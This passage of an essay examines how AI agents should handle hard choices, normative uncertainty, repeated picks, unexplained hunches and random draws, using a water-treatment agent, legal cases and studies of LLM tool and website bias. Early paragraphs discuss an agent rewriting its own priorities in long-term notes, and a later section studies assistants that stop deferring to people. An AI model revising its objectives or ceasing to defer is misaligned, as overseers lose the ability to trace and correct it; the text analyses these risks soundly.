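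Some systems modify their own reward models, the part that scores outcomes. Wang replies that they do this under procedures that humans designed for human purposes. This reply may not settle the matter. An agent built on a language model could deliberate about the fish, write in its long-term notes that the stream comes first, and follow that note from then on. Its later decisions would change even if its designers kept authority over the change, as Wang would say they do.

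Wang suggests that people might trust AI agents more, and hold them accountable more easily, if the agents could resolve hard choices. On trust, Wang notes that we would think something was wrong with a student who found his choice easy. On accountability, picking at random breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, so an agent that always picked at random could hardly answer for its choices. Wang admits that the point about accountability matters only if AI agents can be accountable, which most philosophers doubt.

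An agent that can revise its objectives may come to pursue goals that conflict with those of the people it serves, and objectives that change are harder to trace. People may also want to keep some decisions about values for themselves. An agent would need to adjust its objectives only within limits, but Wang warns that this may differ little from full autonomy. He doesn't decide whether the gains are worth these risks.

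The water utility doesn't seem to have a reason to want its agent to resolve the choice rather than just pick. If the agent picks, it affects one night's water and stays as the engineers tested it. If it resolves the choice by deciding that the stream comes first, it may carry that priority into its next decision about a dangerous contaminant. The utility also doesn't need the agent to be accountable, because the utility can answer for having told it to pick.

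According to Wang, Chang thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. Wang objects that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, and that handing them all to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. The utility's board could avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance, as with the pessimism weight, how to weigh minor illness against damage to the stream.

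### Building in one theory

The board may not know how to weigh the conflicting values. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain when all the facts are known. Cox's chooser thinks one theory may be right but doesn't know which, whereas the experts Wang describes may be certain that several weightings are equally correct.

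Cox argues that it is irrational to pick the most plausible theory and build only that one into a machine. Cox's example is an imaginary automated judge called Chief Justice Robot. Its builders are unsure which of two theories about how judges should decide cases is correct, but they build in only the one they find more plausible.

| Case | Confidence in theory 1 | Ruling | If theory 1 is right | If theory 2 is right |
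|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | For the plaintiff | No mistake | No mistake |
| First | 51% | For the defendant | No mistake | Mistake |
| Second | 90% | For the plaintiff | Minor mistake | No mistake |
| Second | 90% | For the defendant | No mistake | Huge mistake |

In the first case, theory 1 permits either ruling, so the robot might rule for the defendant. But that option is dominated, because ruling for the plaintiff is right on both theories. In the second case, theory 1 requires the robot to rule for the defendant, which means accepting a 10% chance of a huge mistake to avoid a 90% chance of a minor one. If a minor mistake loses 1 point and a huge one loses 100, ruling for the defendant has an expected loss of 10 points, compared with 0.9 for ruling for the plaintiff.

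The builders can fix the first failure fairly easily by still ranking options by theory 1 and using theory 2 to break ties. The water utility's engineers could similarly adapt their program for removing dominated options by giving it a column for each theory instead of one for each possible state of the contaminant.

The second failure is much harder to fix. The ratings of 1 and 100 assume that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox acknowledges that they may use different scales, or none. Suppose the board suspects that poisoning the stream is absolutely forbidden. That theory provides no number to compare with forty upset stomachs. If the board invents an exchange rate between the theories, it has made another arbitrary choice. It would also have to prevent even a very implausible theory from controlling every decision because every mistake is catastrophic under that theory.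 Cox says that nobody has solved this problem, and notes that Gustafsson, whose proof about choosing under ignorance came up earlier, has undermined a leading solution that he once supported.

Defenders of "just pick" can also say that a machine has to follow something. Cox agrees that people must decide despite their uncertainty, and asks how much they should decide at once. A self-driving car must act too quickly for debate, so its designers need to settle a lot in advance, just as human drivers rely on rules of thumb. Judges can often decide one case at a time, which helps because a new case may reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Cox sees promise in machines that remain uncertain about their objectives, act cautiously and ask questions. But such machines need people to answer them, and the water agent has nobody to ask at night.

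Cox's argument is therefore strong against building in one theory and discarding the rest, but weaker against building in a procedure that consults several theories, even a partly arbitrary one. For instance, the board could tell the agent to avoid anything that is a grave wrong under a theory it takes seriously, if avoiding it is at most a minor mistake under the others. This would handle the second case without an exact exchange rate, but the board would still have to say what counts as grave and minor.

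### Swapping Lisbon for Barcelona and back

Even when an agent may pick either option, it can do harm by picking repeatedly. Suppose a travel agent holds a discounted booking in Lisbon and can exchange it for one in Barcelona. Neither holiday is better, so it picks Barcelona. The next day it can exchange Barcelona for Lisbon at full price. Again neither is better, and it picks Lisbon. After two permissible picks, the user has the original holiday at a higher price. Williams reports that Chang used an argument of this form to show that earlier choices must limit later ones.

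On the panel's scores from the earlier holiday example, the model with a weight of 0.6 on architecture supports the first exchange, and the model with a weight of 0.4 supports the second. But all three models score the final booking below the original one. If an agent flips a coin at each exchange, it will make both a quarter of the time, so about 250 out of 1,000 users with the same two offers would pay more for no benefit.

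The agent can prevent this by following a simple rule of never taking an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Having given up discounted Lisbon, it must refuse Lisbon at full price. Williams describes a stricter requirement, under which a choice commits the agent to the weights that would justify it. Choosing Barcelona over discounted Lisbon makes sense only if architecture has a weight above about 0.53, while choosing full-price Lisbon over Barcelona requires a weight below 0.5, so no single weight justifies both exchanges. The stricter requirement would also restrict the agent's later choices between other cities, which the simple rule leaves open.

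The objection to the simple rule is that it makes a choice depend on options that no longer exist. Imagine two travellers who both have a booking in Barcelona and can exchange it for one in Lisbon at full price. They have the same values and the same information, but one of them once turned down a discount on Lisbon. The rule lets only the other traveller make the exchange. Yet refusing the exchange won't bring the discount back, and Lisbon is not worse than Barcelona for either of them.

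This is a good objection if the traveller is making a single choice and the discount has already gone. The rule makes more sense as a policy adopted beforehand, because allowing both exchanges will sometimes lead to a loss, and forbidding the second prevents that loss. An AI agent that handles thousands of bookings is following a policy whether or not its designers have thought about it, so they have good reason to adopt the rule. They must also give the agent a record of the options it has turned down, since it can't follow the rule without one.

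The rule needs an exception for new information. If a strike closes Gaudí's buildings, a full-price trip to Lisbon may become clearly better than Barcelona, and the agent should take it even though it once gave up a cheaper booking. The rule should therefore apply only when the agent would otherwise be picking.

Chang's theory of commitment doesn't prevent the loss by itself, because she says you can undo a commitment a moment after making it. A traveller could commit to architecture on Monday and exchange discounted Lisbon for Barcelona, then commit to saving money on Tuesday and exchange Barcelona for full-price Lisbon. The traveller would have a reason for each exchange but still end up worse off. So a rule about past choices is useful even for someone who never picks.

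### What forced answers teach an assistant

Repeated picks can also mislead an AI assistant that is trying to learn what someone wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this in an assistance game, a mathematical model in which an assistant tries to do what is best for a person but must learn what that is from the person's choices. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

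When an assistant is unsure what a person prefers, letting the person decide is always an optimal move if their choices always match their preferences. A person who makes mistakes might stop something they would have liked, so deferring to them may not be optimal. Benavoli and colleagues prove that in that case an assistant will defer only if it takes account of its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games with people who made mistakes, an assistant that used only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

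Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, without letting them say they can't choose. Benavoli and colleagues argue that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may answer at random, and so give different answers when asked again. An assistant that assumes everyone has a complete ranking of the options will mistake this rational person's inconsistency for error.

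Suppose an assistant repeatedly asks you to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, and you pick each city about half the time. It could infer that you value them equally. But then Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper, and you still pick each city about half the time. If the assistant assumes that you have a single score for each holiday, it must conclude that your answers are too noisy to reflect the discount. It then has less reason to let you overrule it, even though you have made no mistake.

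People who avoid changing their answers cause a different error. If you pick Lisbon once and stick to it, you will look consistent, and the assistant will conclude that you prefer Lisbon. Wang points out that the choice alone doesn't show whether you preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking the matter over.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people leave options unranked and having the assistant learn several scores for each option instead of one. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" answer would work at scale, because most people don't know the concept and might confuse it with indifference or uncertainty. An assistant could instead let people say "I can't choose" and then offer a small discount on one option, as in the small-improvement test. If they still can't choose, it should ask whether more information would help.

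## Acting on judgement that cannot be put into words

An agent that treats the water without giving a reason may be acting on a pattern in the plant's readings that it can't describe, rather than picking arbitrarily.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge that cannot be put into words tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, you can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but would struggle to explain how.

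*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in intensive care units for newborns. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

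Acting on a hunch differs from picking because the facts of the case can influence a hunch, so it can be right more often than chance. A skilled nurse suspects an infection more often when a baby has one than when it doesn't. A nurse who tossed a coin would suspect infection equally often in both cases, and would be right only by chance. However, plenty of hunches are no better than a coin toss.

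### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had long studied experts, such as firefighters, whose intuitions are good. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them, including good feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

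Training can't create regularities that don't exist in the world, so if harmful contaminants leave no common trace in the plant's readings, the water agent can't learn to recognise them. But software may be able to use cues that are too faint or too numerous for people, and it can use familiar cues more consistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the researcher built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people give different answers to the same case on different days. Language models can also be inconsistent in this way, so the engineer should give the agent the same readings several times and see whether its verdict changes.

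AI seems to have an even better opportunity to learn. A model can train on more cases than a nurse will see in a career, and its training corrects each error at once. But the corrections are only as good as the recorded outcomes. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. The water agent could similarly acquire an undeserved record of success. If it treats the water whenever it suspects harm, and nobody falls ill, each treatment will look like a success even if the contaminant was harmless.

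### What a track record can justify

Suppose the agent reports that the contaminant is harmful and can't say why, but the engineers have a record of how often its past verdicts were correct. The record is a second-order reason to follow the agent, because it supports following the verdict whichever way it goes. Vermeule's reason for tossing a coin over the lizards was also second-order, but the result of a coin toss isn't evidence about lizards. A reliable agent's verdict is evidence about the water, so the record and the verdict together can amount to a first-order reason, which the engineers can check even though nobody can state what the agent noticed.

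The record has to be long enough to rule out luck. Suppose the engineers test the agent on samples, half of them harmful, and it gets 70% right. The table shows how often an agent that tossed a coin would do at least as well.

| Test cases | Correct verdicts | Chance of doing this well by tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% |
| 50 | 35 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 70 | less than 0.01% |

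A reasonable test would use 37 samples and require at least 24 correct verdicts. An agent that tossed a coin would pass slightly less than 5% of the time, and an agent that was right 70% of the time would pass about 80% of the time. If the engineers tested twenty agents that were only guessing, one would probably pass, so they should test any winner again on new samples. They should also balance the samples between harmful and harmless. If 90% were harmless, an agent that called everything harmless would score 90% without any skill.

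Even if the agent does better than chance, its verdict may not settle what to do about the water. Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time, whether or not the contaminant is harmful, and it says "harmful". An expert who had put the probability of harm at 0.2 should raise it to about 0.37, and one who had put it at 0.8 should raise it to about 0.90. Waiting is still best at 0.37, treating at 0.90, and partial treatment at some probabilities in between, so all three options are still admissible. The verdict would make treating best across the experts' whole range only if the agent's accuracy were above about 83%. To show that at the usual 5% significance level, the agent would have to get at least 47 out of 50 samples right. Even an agent with a true accuracy of 90% would do this only about a quarter of the time, so the engineers would need a longer test.

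A weaker hunch can still be useful. Suppose one agent follows a hunch that is right 70% of the time, treating if it suspects harm and waiting if it doesn't, while another tosses a coin between treating and waiting. If the contaminant is harmful, following the hunch yields 35 on average and the coin yields 25. If it is harmless, the averages are 85 and 75. The hunch is 10 points better in both cases, so an agent can prefer it to the coin without knowing how likely the contaminant is to be harmful.

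The agent may also state how confident it is. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because it often depends on how well their information fits together rather than on how good it is. An agent's stated confidence needs its own track record. The engineers can count how often it was right in the balanced test cases where it claimed to be 90% sure. If it was right in only 35 out of 50, they should read its "90%" as about 70%. This correction could change the decision. If the agent says "harmful" and is right 90% of the time, an expert who started at a 0.2 probability of harm should move to about 0.69 and treat the water. If it is right 70% of the time, the same expert should move only to about 0.37 and wait.

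### Familiar cases and new ones

The agent's track record is weaker evidence here because nobody has studied the contaminant in the water. Suppose 88 of its 100 past verdicts were right, which is above the 83% accuracy it needs. It got 83 of 90 right on familiar contaminants, but only 5 of 10 on new ones. Tonight's case resembles those ten, on which the agent seems to have done no better than chance, although ten cases are too few to prove that.

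Experts, too, can be skilled at some tasks in their field and less skilled at others. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and that auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. They consider it a mark of real expertise to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

Engineers can test for this, but not with the usual method. Designers usually hold back about 10% of the training data and check whether the model predicts the outcomes (Selbst 2017, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*). A random tenth of the plant's data would contain mostly familiar contaminants, so the engineers should instead hold back every sample of certain contaminants, then measure the agent's accuracy on those and check whether it reports that they are new to it. Under genuine uncertainty there may be no comparable cases, and then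 no record can help.

### Accuracy without explanation

People have long disagreed, especially in medicine, about whether they should accept an agent's verdicts without an explanation, even when it has a good record on the right kind of case.

Those who would accept such judgements from AI point out that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments with persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would obviously make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers had good reasons to expect that high doses of beta-carotene and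 a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because the people taking them got more cancer and died at a higher rate. If careful testing is more trustworthy than theory in such a field, some patients will die because a less accurate system was chosen for its ability to explain itself. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems.

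One reply is that a test may measure accuracy on the wrong question. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have sent the asthma patients home.

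Defenders of unexplained systems can say of this example that the network accurately predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a purpose nobody had tested. Critics can answer that the hospital's own records would have kept confirming the predictions, so someone had to see what the network had learned about asthma to notice the danger. The critics seem right that people discover such a mismatch by examining what the system has learned, and the defenders seem right that the remedy is to test the system on the decision it will actually make. A test of the water agent should therefore measure whether untreated water would have harmed people, rather than whether anyone fell ill after the plant had treated it.

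Another reply is that a less accurate system can lead to better decisions if it gives reasons, because people may follow it more often. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time. An unexplained system is right 90% of the time, but the doctor follows it in only 40% of cases. A system that gives reasons is right 85% of the time, and the doctor follows it in 90% of cases. If the doctor's trust is unrelated to which verdicts are correct, patients get the right decision 78% of the time with the first system and 83.5% with the second. This argument depends on the numbers, and an explanation can also persuade a doctor to follow a bad verdict. It also doesn't apply to the water agent, which acts on its own verdicts at night.

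An AI system that acts alone raises a different problem, because nobody can catch an odd verdict before it takes effect. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The water agent acts autonomously, so the stronger objection applies to it.

### The double-standard charge

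Some defenders of unexplained systems say that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold people. The nurses couldn't explain their hunches either, and a sensible hospital would still have let them speak up.

Cox makes a version of this point about judges, who are supposed to be models of how to explain a decision. Cox thinks an uncertain judge should weigh several legal theories, but a judge who does so will often leave that weighing out of the published opinion. Even an honest judge's explanation can therefore be incomplete and fail to match how the judge decided, so the demand for such an explanation doesn't favour human judges over machines. This is a good argument against automatically preferring people, but not against asking for explanations, since one could just as well conclude that judges should explain more.

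*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* frames the dispute better. We expect people to be able to explain only the decisions that call for an explanation, and the same should go for AI. A nurse who orders an extra blood test for a child on a hunch owes the parents very little explanation, but a nurse or a machine that wanted to operate on a hunch would owe them a great deal.

There is still a reason to be stricter with software in some cases. When one nurse has a bad hunch, a colleague may have a different one, but copies of the same agent at a hundred plants will probably share the same mistake. A hospital can also question a nurse about particular incidents, as the researchers did. Engineers have a partial substitute, which Selbst describes. They can change one input at a time and see how the output changes, and they can ask the designers what data they used. If the water agent's verdict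 flips whenever the reading from one sensor changes, the engineers have learned something about its hunch that the agent couldn't tell them. (Whether the reasons an agent does state are its real ones is another matter.)

### A detective's hunch

American law on police stops follows the opposite view and requires reasons that an officer can state. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had patrolled the same part of downtown for 30 years, noticed two men on a street corner one afternoon in 1963. He couldn't say exactly what had drawn his attention, only that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He watched from a shop entrance as they took turns walking past the same store window and peering in, about a dozen times in all, and conferred after each trip. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, so he followed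 them, patted them down and found two revolvers.

The Court upheld the search. It held that an officer who stops someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify the intrusion, and it has since repeated that a hunch is not enough. McFadden's hunch may have been excellent, but legally it served only to make him look more closely, and what he then saw justified the search. The Court reasoned that constitutional limits on the police mean little unless a neutral judge can at some point examine what they did. A judge can assess whether a dozen trips past a shop window justified a search, but would have had no way to assess McFadden's decision if he had said only that "they didn't look right".

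In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) argues that a good track record, though a judge can examine it, is not enough to justify a search warrant. The paper's example is an imaginary Contraband Detector, which uses more than a hundred variables to find homes that contain illegal weapons. It is right 80% of the time, but it displays only an address. The police ask for a warrant to search one of these homes, with the detector's accuracy as their only evidence. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, because the police must be able to explain why the facts point to a crime, and the judge must be able to weigh that explanation against the best innocent one.

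This requirement protects more than accuracy. The detector might rely heavily on people's religion, politics or race, which would be objectionable even if it improved the predictions. The person whose home the police want to search also has a side of the story, and nobody can consider it without knowing what looked suspicious. And officers who expect to explain themselves have a reason to behave better.

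Stated reasons don't guarantee any of this, as the litigation over New York City's stop-and-frisk programme showed. Officers often justified stops by citing "furtive movements", which one officer testified could include changing direction or walking in a certain way. Only 6% of the stops led to arrests. Brennan-Marquez takes this as a sign that the explanations were empty. That seems right, but it means the statistics helped show that they were empty, so a court has reason to want both explanations and statistics.

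Selbst agrees that the law requires more than a probability but objects that the detector is unrealistic. The police don't have to use a system that reveals only an address. A judge could require them to disclose the system's training data and test results, including tests of how much a given input affects its output. This would address the worry about race or religion fairly well. It would be less help to the person whose home the police want to search, who needs to know what the evidence was in this case, not just how the system generally works.

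Courts already accept alerts from drug-detection dogs, which can't explain their judgements. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog had alerted to the smell of drugs at the door of a truck. The officer found none of the drugs the dog was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. The Court held unanimously that a dog's good results in controlled tests can be enough to justify a search after an alert, provided the defendant has a chance to challenge them. It considered such tests a better guide to a dog's reliability than records from the field. Officers usually don't search a car if the dog doesn't alert, so drugs the dog misses go unnoticed. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. The Court added that an alert may count for less if the officer prompted the dog or the conditions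 were unfamiliar.

Brennan-Marquez argues that drug dogs differ from the Contraband Detector because an officer sees the alert happen and can judge whether something went wrong. One court rejected an alert largely because the dog had been working in sweltering heat and in an unfamiliar situation. People also know what a drug dog responds to. But the difference is one of degree. A detector that reported which inputs mattered most, and warned when a case was unlike its training data, would give a judge much of what an officer learns from watching a dog.

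The water agent is closer to the dog than to the Contraband Detector. It doesn't search anyone's home, and the engineer knows roughly what it responds to, namely the plant's readings. A good record on new contaminants could therefore justify following its verdict without an explanation. The engineer should still find out whether anything else influences it. If the agent also received customers' complaints, it might learn to treat water more readily for districts that complain a lot, and its overall accuracy might not show how well it served the others.

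Without such a record, the agent can use its hunch as McFadden used his. It can take a second sample or check another sensor, and look for something it can show the engineer in the morning.

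## Picking and drawing lots

Suppose the agent learns nothing new from the second sample and has no hunch with a good track record. It still has to do something about the water that night.

### Four ways to decide

Peter Stone, whose account of picking came up earlier, names four ways to decide once reasons are exhausted: picking, judging, deferring and randomising.

Picking is the quickest method. An agent that needs a name for a temporary file can take the first one that comes up, because nobody gains if it spends longer on the choice. The drawback is that something still influences the pick, such as the order of a list, and the chooser usually doesn't know what it was.

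Judging means acting on a hunch, so it suits only a chooser with a good record on similar cases.

Deferring means letting someone else decide. The other person may know more, or may simply have a better right to decide. Judge Noonan wanted the court to defer to the Secretary over the lizards because the Secretary was the umpire, not because the Secretary had counted them.

A chooser can also copy the majority. Keynes described people who do this because they distrust their own judgement and think others may be better informed. Vermeule points out that if the others are copying too, their choices may carry no information. Suppose ten utilities meet the same contaminant one after another. The first utility's agent picks treatment, and each later agent copies the ones before it. The tenth sees nine utilities treating their water and takes this as strong evidence for treatment, although none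 of the agents knew anything about whether to treat.

Randomising means choosing by a process that has known chances and that nobody controls, such as a coin toss or a random-number generator. It takes slightly more trouble than picking, but the chooser can state each option's chance in advance and show afterwards that nothing else influenced the result.

An agent could instead fall back on a default, such as leaving things as they are. Vermeule gives the usual argument for this, that any change has drawbacks and its benefits are speculative. But leaving the water alone means waiting, which turns out well only if the contaminant is harmless. The Secretary couldn't use the default, because the law required a new ruling.

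### The case for a coin

Vermeule thinks coin flips are most attractive when people need an impartial way to break a tie, as when officials settle a tied election by lot, or when deciding carefully would do more harm than deciding badly.

His example of the second kind is child custody, where he draws on Jon Elster and the legal scholar Robert Mnookin. A court that investigates two parents at length may find out which is slightly better for the child, but the dispute can hurt the child more than living with the slightly worse parent would. If so, tossing a coin at the start might be the best available procedure. Vermeule applies the same reasoning to an agency considering a new defence against terrorists at a nuclear plant. An investigation might reduce the danger, or it might alert terrorists to the weakness, and nobody can tell which. He thinks the agency could sensibly toss a coin right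 away.

The argument for deciding custody by coin toss needs some limits. A coin gives a violent parent the same chance as a kind one, so the court must first rule out unfit parents, which takes some of the investigation the coin was supposed to avoid. A lottery known in advance also changes how people behave. A parent who would have expected to lose in court now has an even chance, and may demand a toss instead of settling.

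For AI agents, impartiality is a stronger reason to draw lots than saving time, because an agent can compare options quickly but its designers often can't tell what influences its choices. A random draw removes that influence from the final step, but not from earlier steps such as listing the options. If the agent lists two forms of full treatment, "treat with chlorine" and "treat with ozone", alongside partial treatment and waiting, an even draw gives full treatment a one-half chance instead of the one-third chance it would have as a single option.

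Someone also has to be able to check the draw. Vermeule imagines an agency that says it flipped a coin and got the result its officials already wanted, and suggests that a doubtful court could demand to watch the flip. The water utility can get much the same protection by having the engineers' program make the draw. The program should record the options and their chances, then draw only once, because an agent that can reject a number and draw again is still picking.

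### Judulang v. Holder

American judges have been hostile to deciding by coin toss. The best-known recent remark comes from *Judulang v. Holder*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in December 2011. According to Willamette Law Online (2011), the Board of Immigration Appeals had long let lawful permanent residents who faced deportation over a criminal conviction apply for a waiver. It then let residents who hadn't left the country since their conviction apply only if their legal ground for deportation was worded much like a ground for refusing someone entry.

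Justice Elena Kagan compared this to letting people apply if a coin came up heads. She wrote that the Court would reverse a coin-flip policy "in an instant" because an agency must act on relevant factors.

Kagan's remark could be read broadly to mean that an agency may never decide by coin toss. Some of her language supports this reading. JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down deportation discretionary waiver policy* (2011) quotes her as writing, "We must reverse an agency policy when we cannot discern a reason for it." She also rejected the government's argument that the rule saved money, observing that if cheapness were enough, coin flips would be a valid way to decide who could apply. This observation counts against defending lotteries on the ground that they are cheap.

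Vermeule prefers a narrower reading, on which the board's test was faulty because it had nothing to do with the purposes of immigration law. The JURIST passage also supports this reading, since it describes the rule as "unmoored" from those purposes. The board could have considered the seriousness of a person's crime and the strength of their ties to the country. A coin flip would have replaced those reasons, whereas Vermeule would flip a coin only after the reasons had run out.

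The narrow reading fits the case better. A court can discern a reason for tossing a coin if the agency must rule, has evidence that favours neither side and wants to keep its own bias out. Kagan's remark about cost concerned only cheapness, so it does not rule out a coin toss that has other advantages. Vermeule says only that the opinion is unclear and that the narrow reading does not defeat his argument.

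He also claims, too strongly, that agencies never use random devices for picking. When employers asked for more skilled-worker visas than the yearly cap allowed, US immigration authorities chose among the petitions by lottery, and a federal court in Oregon upheld the practice in 2017. Because of the cap, the authorities had to turn some employers away, which gave them a second-order reason that was missing in *Judulang*.

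A coin toss is also harder to defend when it would change an earlier choice. Justice Breyer, who imagined the administrator choosing a side of the road by coin toss, denied that a toss would be enough to justify changing the rule later. Once everyone drives on the right, they have a first-order reason to keep doing so. Similarly, an AI agent that has picked a chemical supplier shouldn't draw lots again every week if each switch requires new pipes and training.

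### Checking the lottery before using it

Waiting and treating are both admissible in the water case, but the agent has a better option than tossing a coin between them. If the contaminant is harmful, the coin toss yields 50 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 25. If it is harmless, the toss yields 50 or 100, an average of 75.

| Method | Average if harmful | Average if harmless |
|---|---|---|
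| Even draw between treating and waiting | 25 | 75 |
| Even draw among all three admissible options | 26.7 | 75 |
| Partial treatment, no draw | 30 | 75 |
| Even draw between treating and partial treatment | 40 | 62.5 |
| Even draw between partial treatment and waiting | 15 | 87.5 |

Partial treatment does as well as a coin toss if the contaminant is harmless and 5 points better if the contaminant is harmful. Its expected benefit is therefore higher at every probability of harm the experts defend, by 1 point at 0.2 and by 4 points at 0.8. It also beats an even draw among all three options, for the same reason.

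Weighting the coin doesn't help. Treating the water 80% of the time and otherwise waiting averages 40 and 60, while an even draw between treatment and partial treatment averages 40 and 62.5.

The engineers can test any lottery by checking that its options all tie for best at a single probability that the experts defend, as they must. Treating and partial treatment tie for best at about 0.56, and partial treatment and waiting tie for best at about 0.45, so the agent may draw between either pair. Treating and waiting tie at 0.5, but partial treatment is better than both there, so the agent may not draw between those two.

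No single agent receives the average. Once the coin has landed, the agent will either treat or wait, and neither option is dominated. An agent that simply picks treatment has therefore not made this mistake, but one that tosses a coin adopts the lottery before it knows the result. If a hundred plants face the same harmful contaminant and each tosses a coin, they can expect about 2,500 points in total, while partial treatment would guarantee them 3,000.

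### How language models pick among equivalent tools

Language models write by sampling each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Several experiments have found that their picks vary much less from one occasion to the next than this sampling might lead you to expect.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models requests that any of five online tools could handle, such as a weather forecast or a translation. They used ten groups of five tools and 100 requests per group. They repeated each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool appeared once in every position.

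To measure bias, Blankenstein and colleagues compared each tool's share of the selections with an even 20%, added up the differences and halved the total. If a model chooses one tool 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, the differences are 40, 10, 10, 10 and 10, so the measure is 40%. This is the share of selections that would have to move to make the spread even. A model that always chose the same tool would score 80%. The researchers then made the same calculation for positions in the list and averaged the two results.

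| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 33.0% | 16.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.0% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ToolLLaMA | 27.7% | 39.1% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.9% | 50.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 42.3% | 37.7% |

The models differed in ways the average doesn't show. DeepSeek's model chose largely by position in the list, so a designer could even out much of its behaviour by shuffling the list before each request. Shuffling would help less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a stronger preference for particular tools.

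Part of that preference came from the tools' descriptions. Models tended to choose a tool whose description resembled the request, and scrambling the descriptions changed their choices more than scrambling the names did. But the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40% of the variation. When they further trained a small model on text full of references to one tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A company might therefore win business from AI agents by filling the web with its own documentation.

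In the proposed remedy, a small model first lists the tools that can do the job, and ordinary software then picks one of them at random, with equal odds. In tests, the small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two tools were suitable. GPT-4.1 mini's selections became much more even with this method.

This is a good method for tools that are interchangeable, with three cautions. A tool that the filter keeps missing never gets into the draw, so some of the old bias can survive in the filter. Two tools that can both answer a request also may not be equally good, since one may be slower or more expensive, so the engineers should remove dominated tools before drawing. And an even draw among tools gives companies a reason to list the same tool many times. A firm with ten copies on a list with four rivals would win 71% of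 the draws. Drawing a company first and then one of its tools would prevent this, as long as the firm can't also pose as ten companies.

### When a favourite beats a better option

A habit that breaks ties may also override reasons. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, then compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position on the list. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

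Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models that chose only one of them took the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were reversed, they took the worse item 2% of the time. When the models had no clear preference between the sites, they took it 19% of the time.

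A model might have good grounds for trusting a site such as Booking.com, which could have better refunds or fewer false listings that the requirements in the study wouldn't show. But Song and colleagues also swapped the sites' names while keeping the items' titles and content the same. In shopping, moving an item from a disfavoured site to a favoured one raised its selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models justified a choice by assuming the favoured site usually had low prices. When Song and colleagues gave both products the same price, the preference shrank but remained. For Qwen3.5-27B, the favoured site's share fell only from about 96% to 94%.

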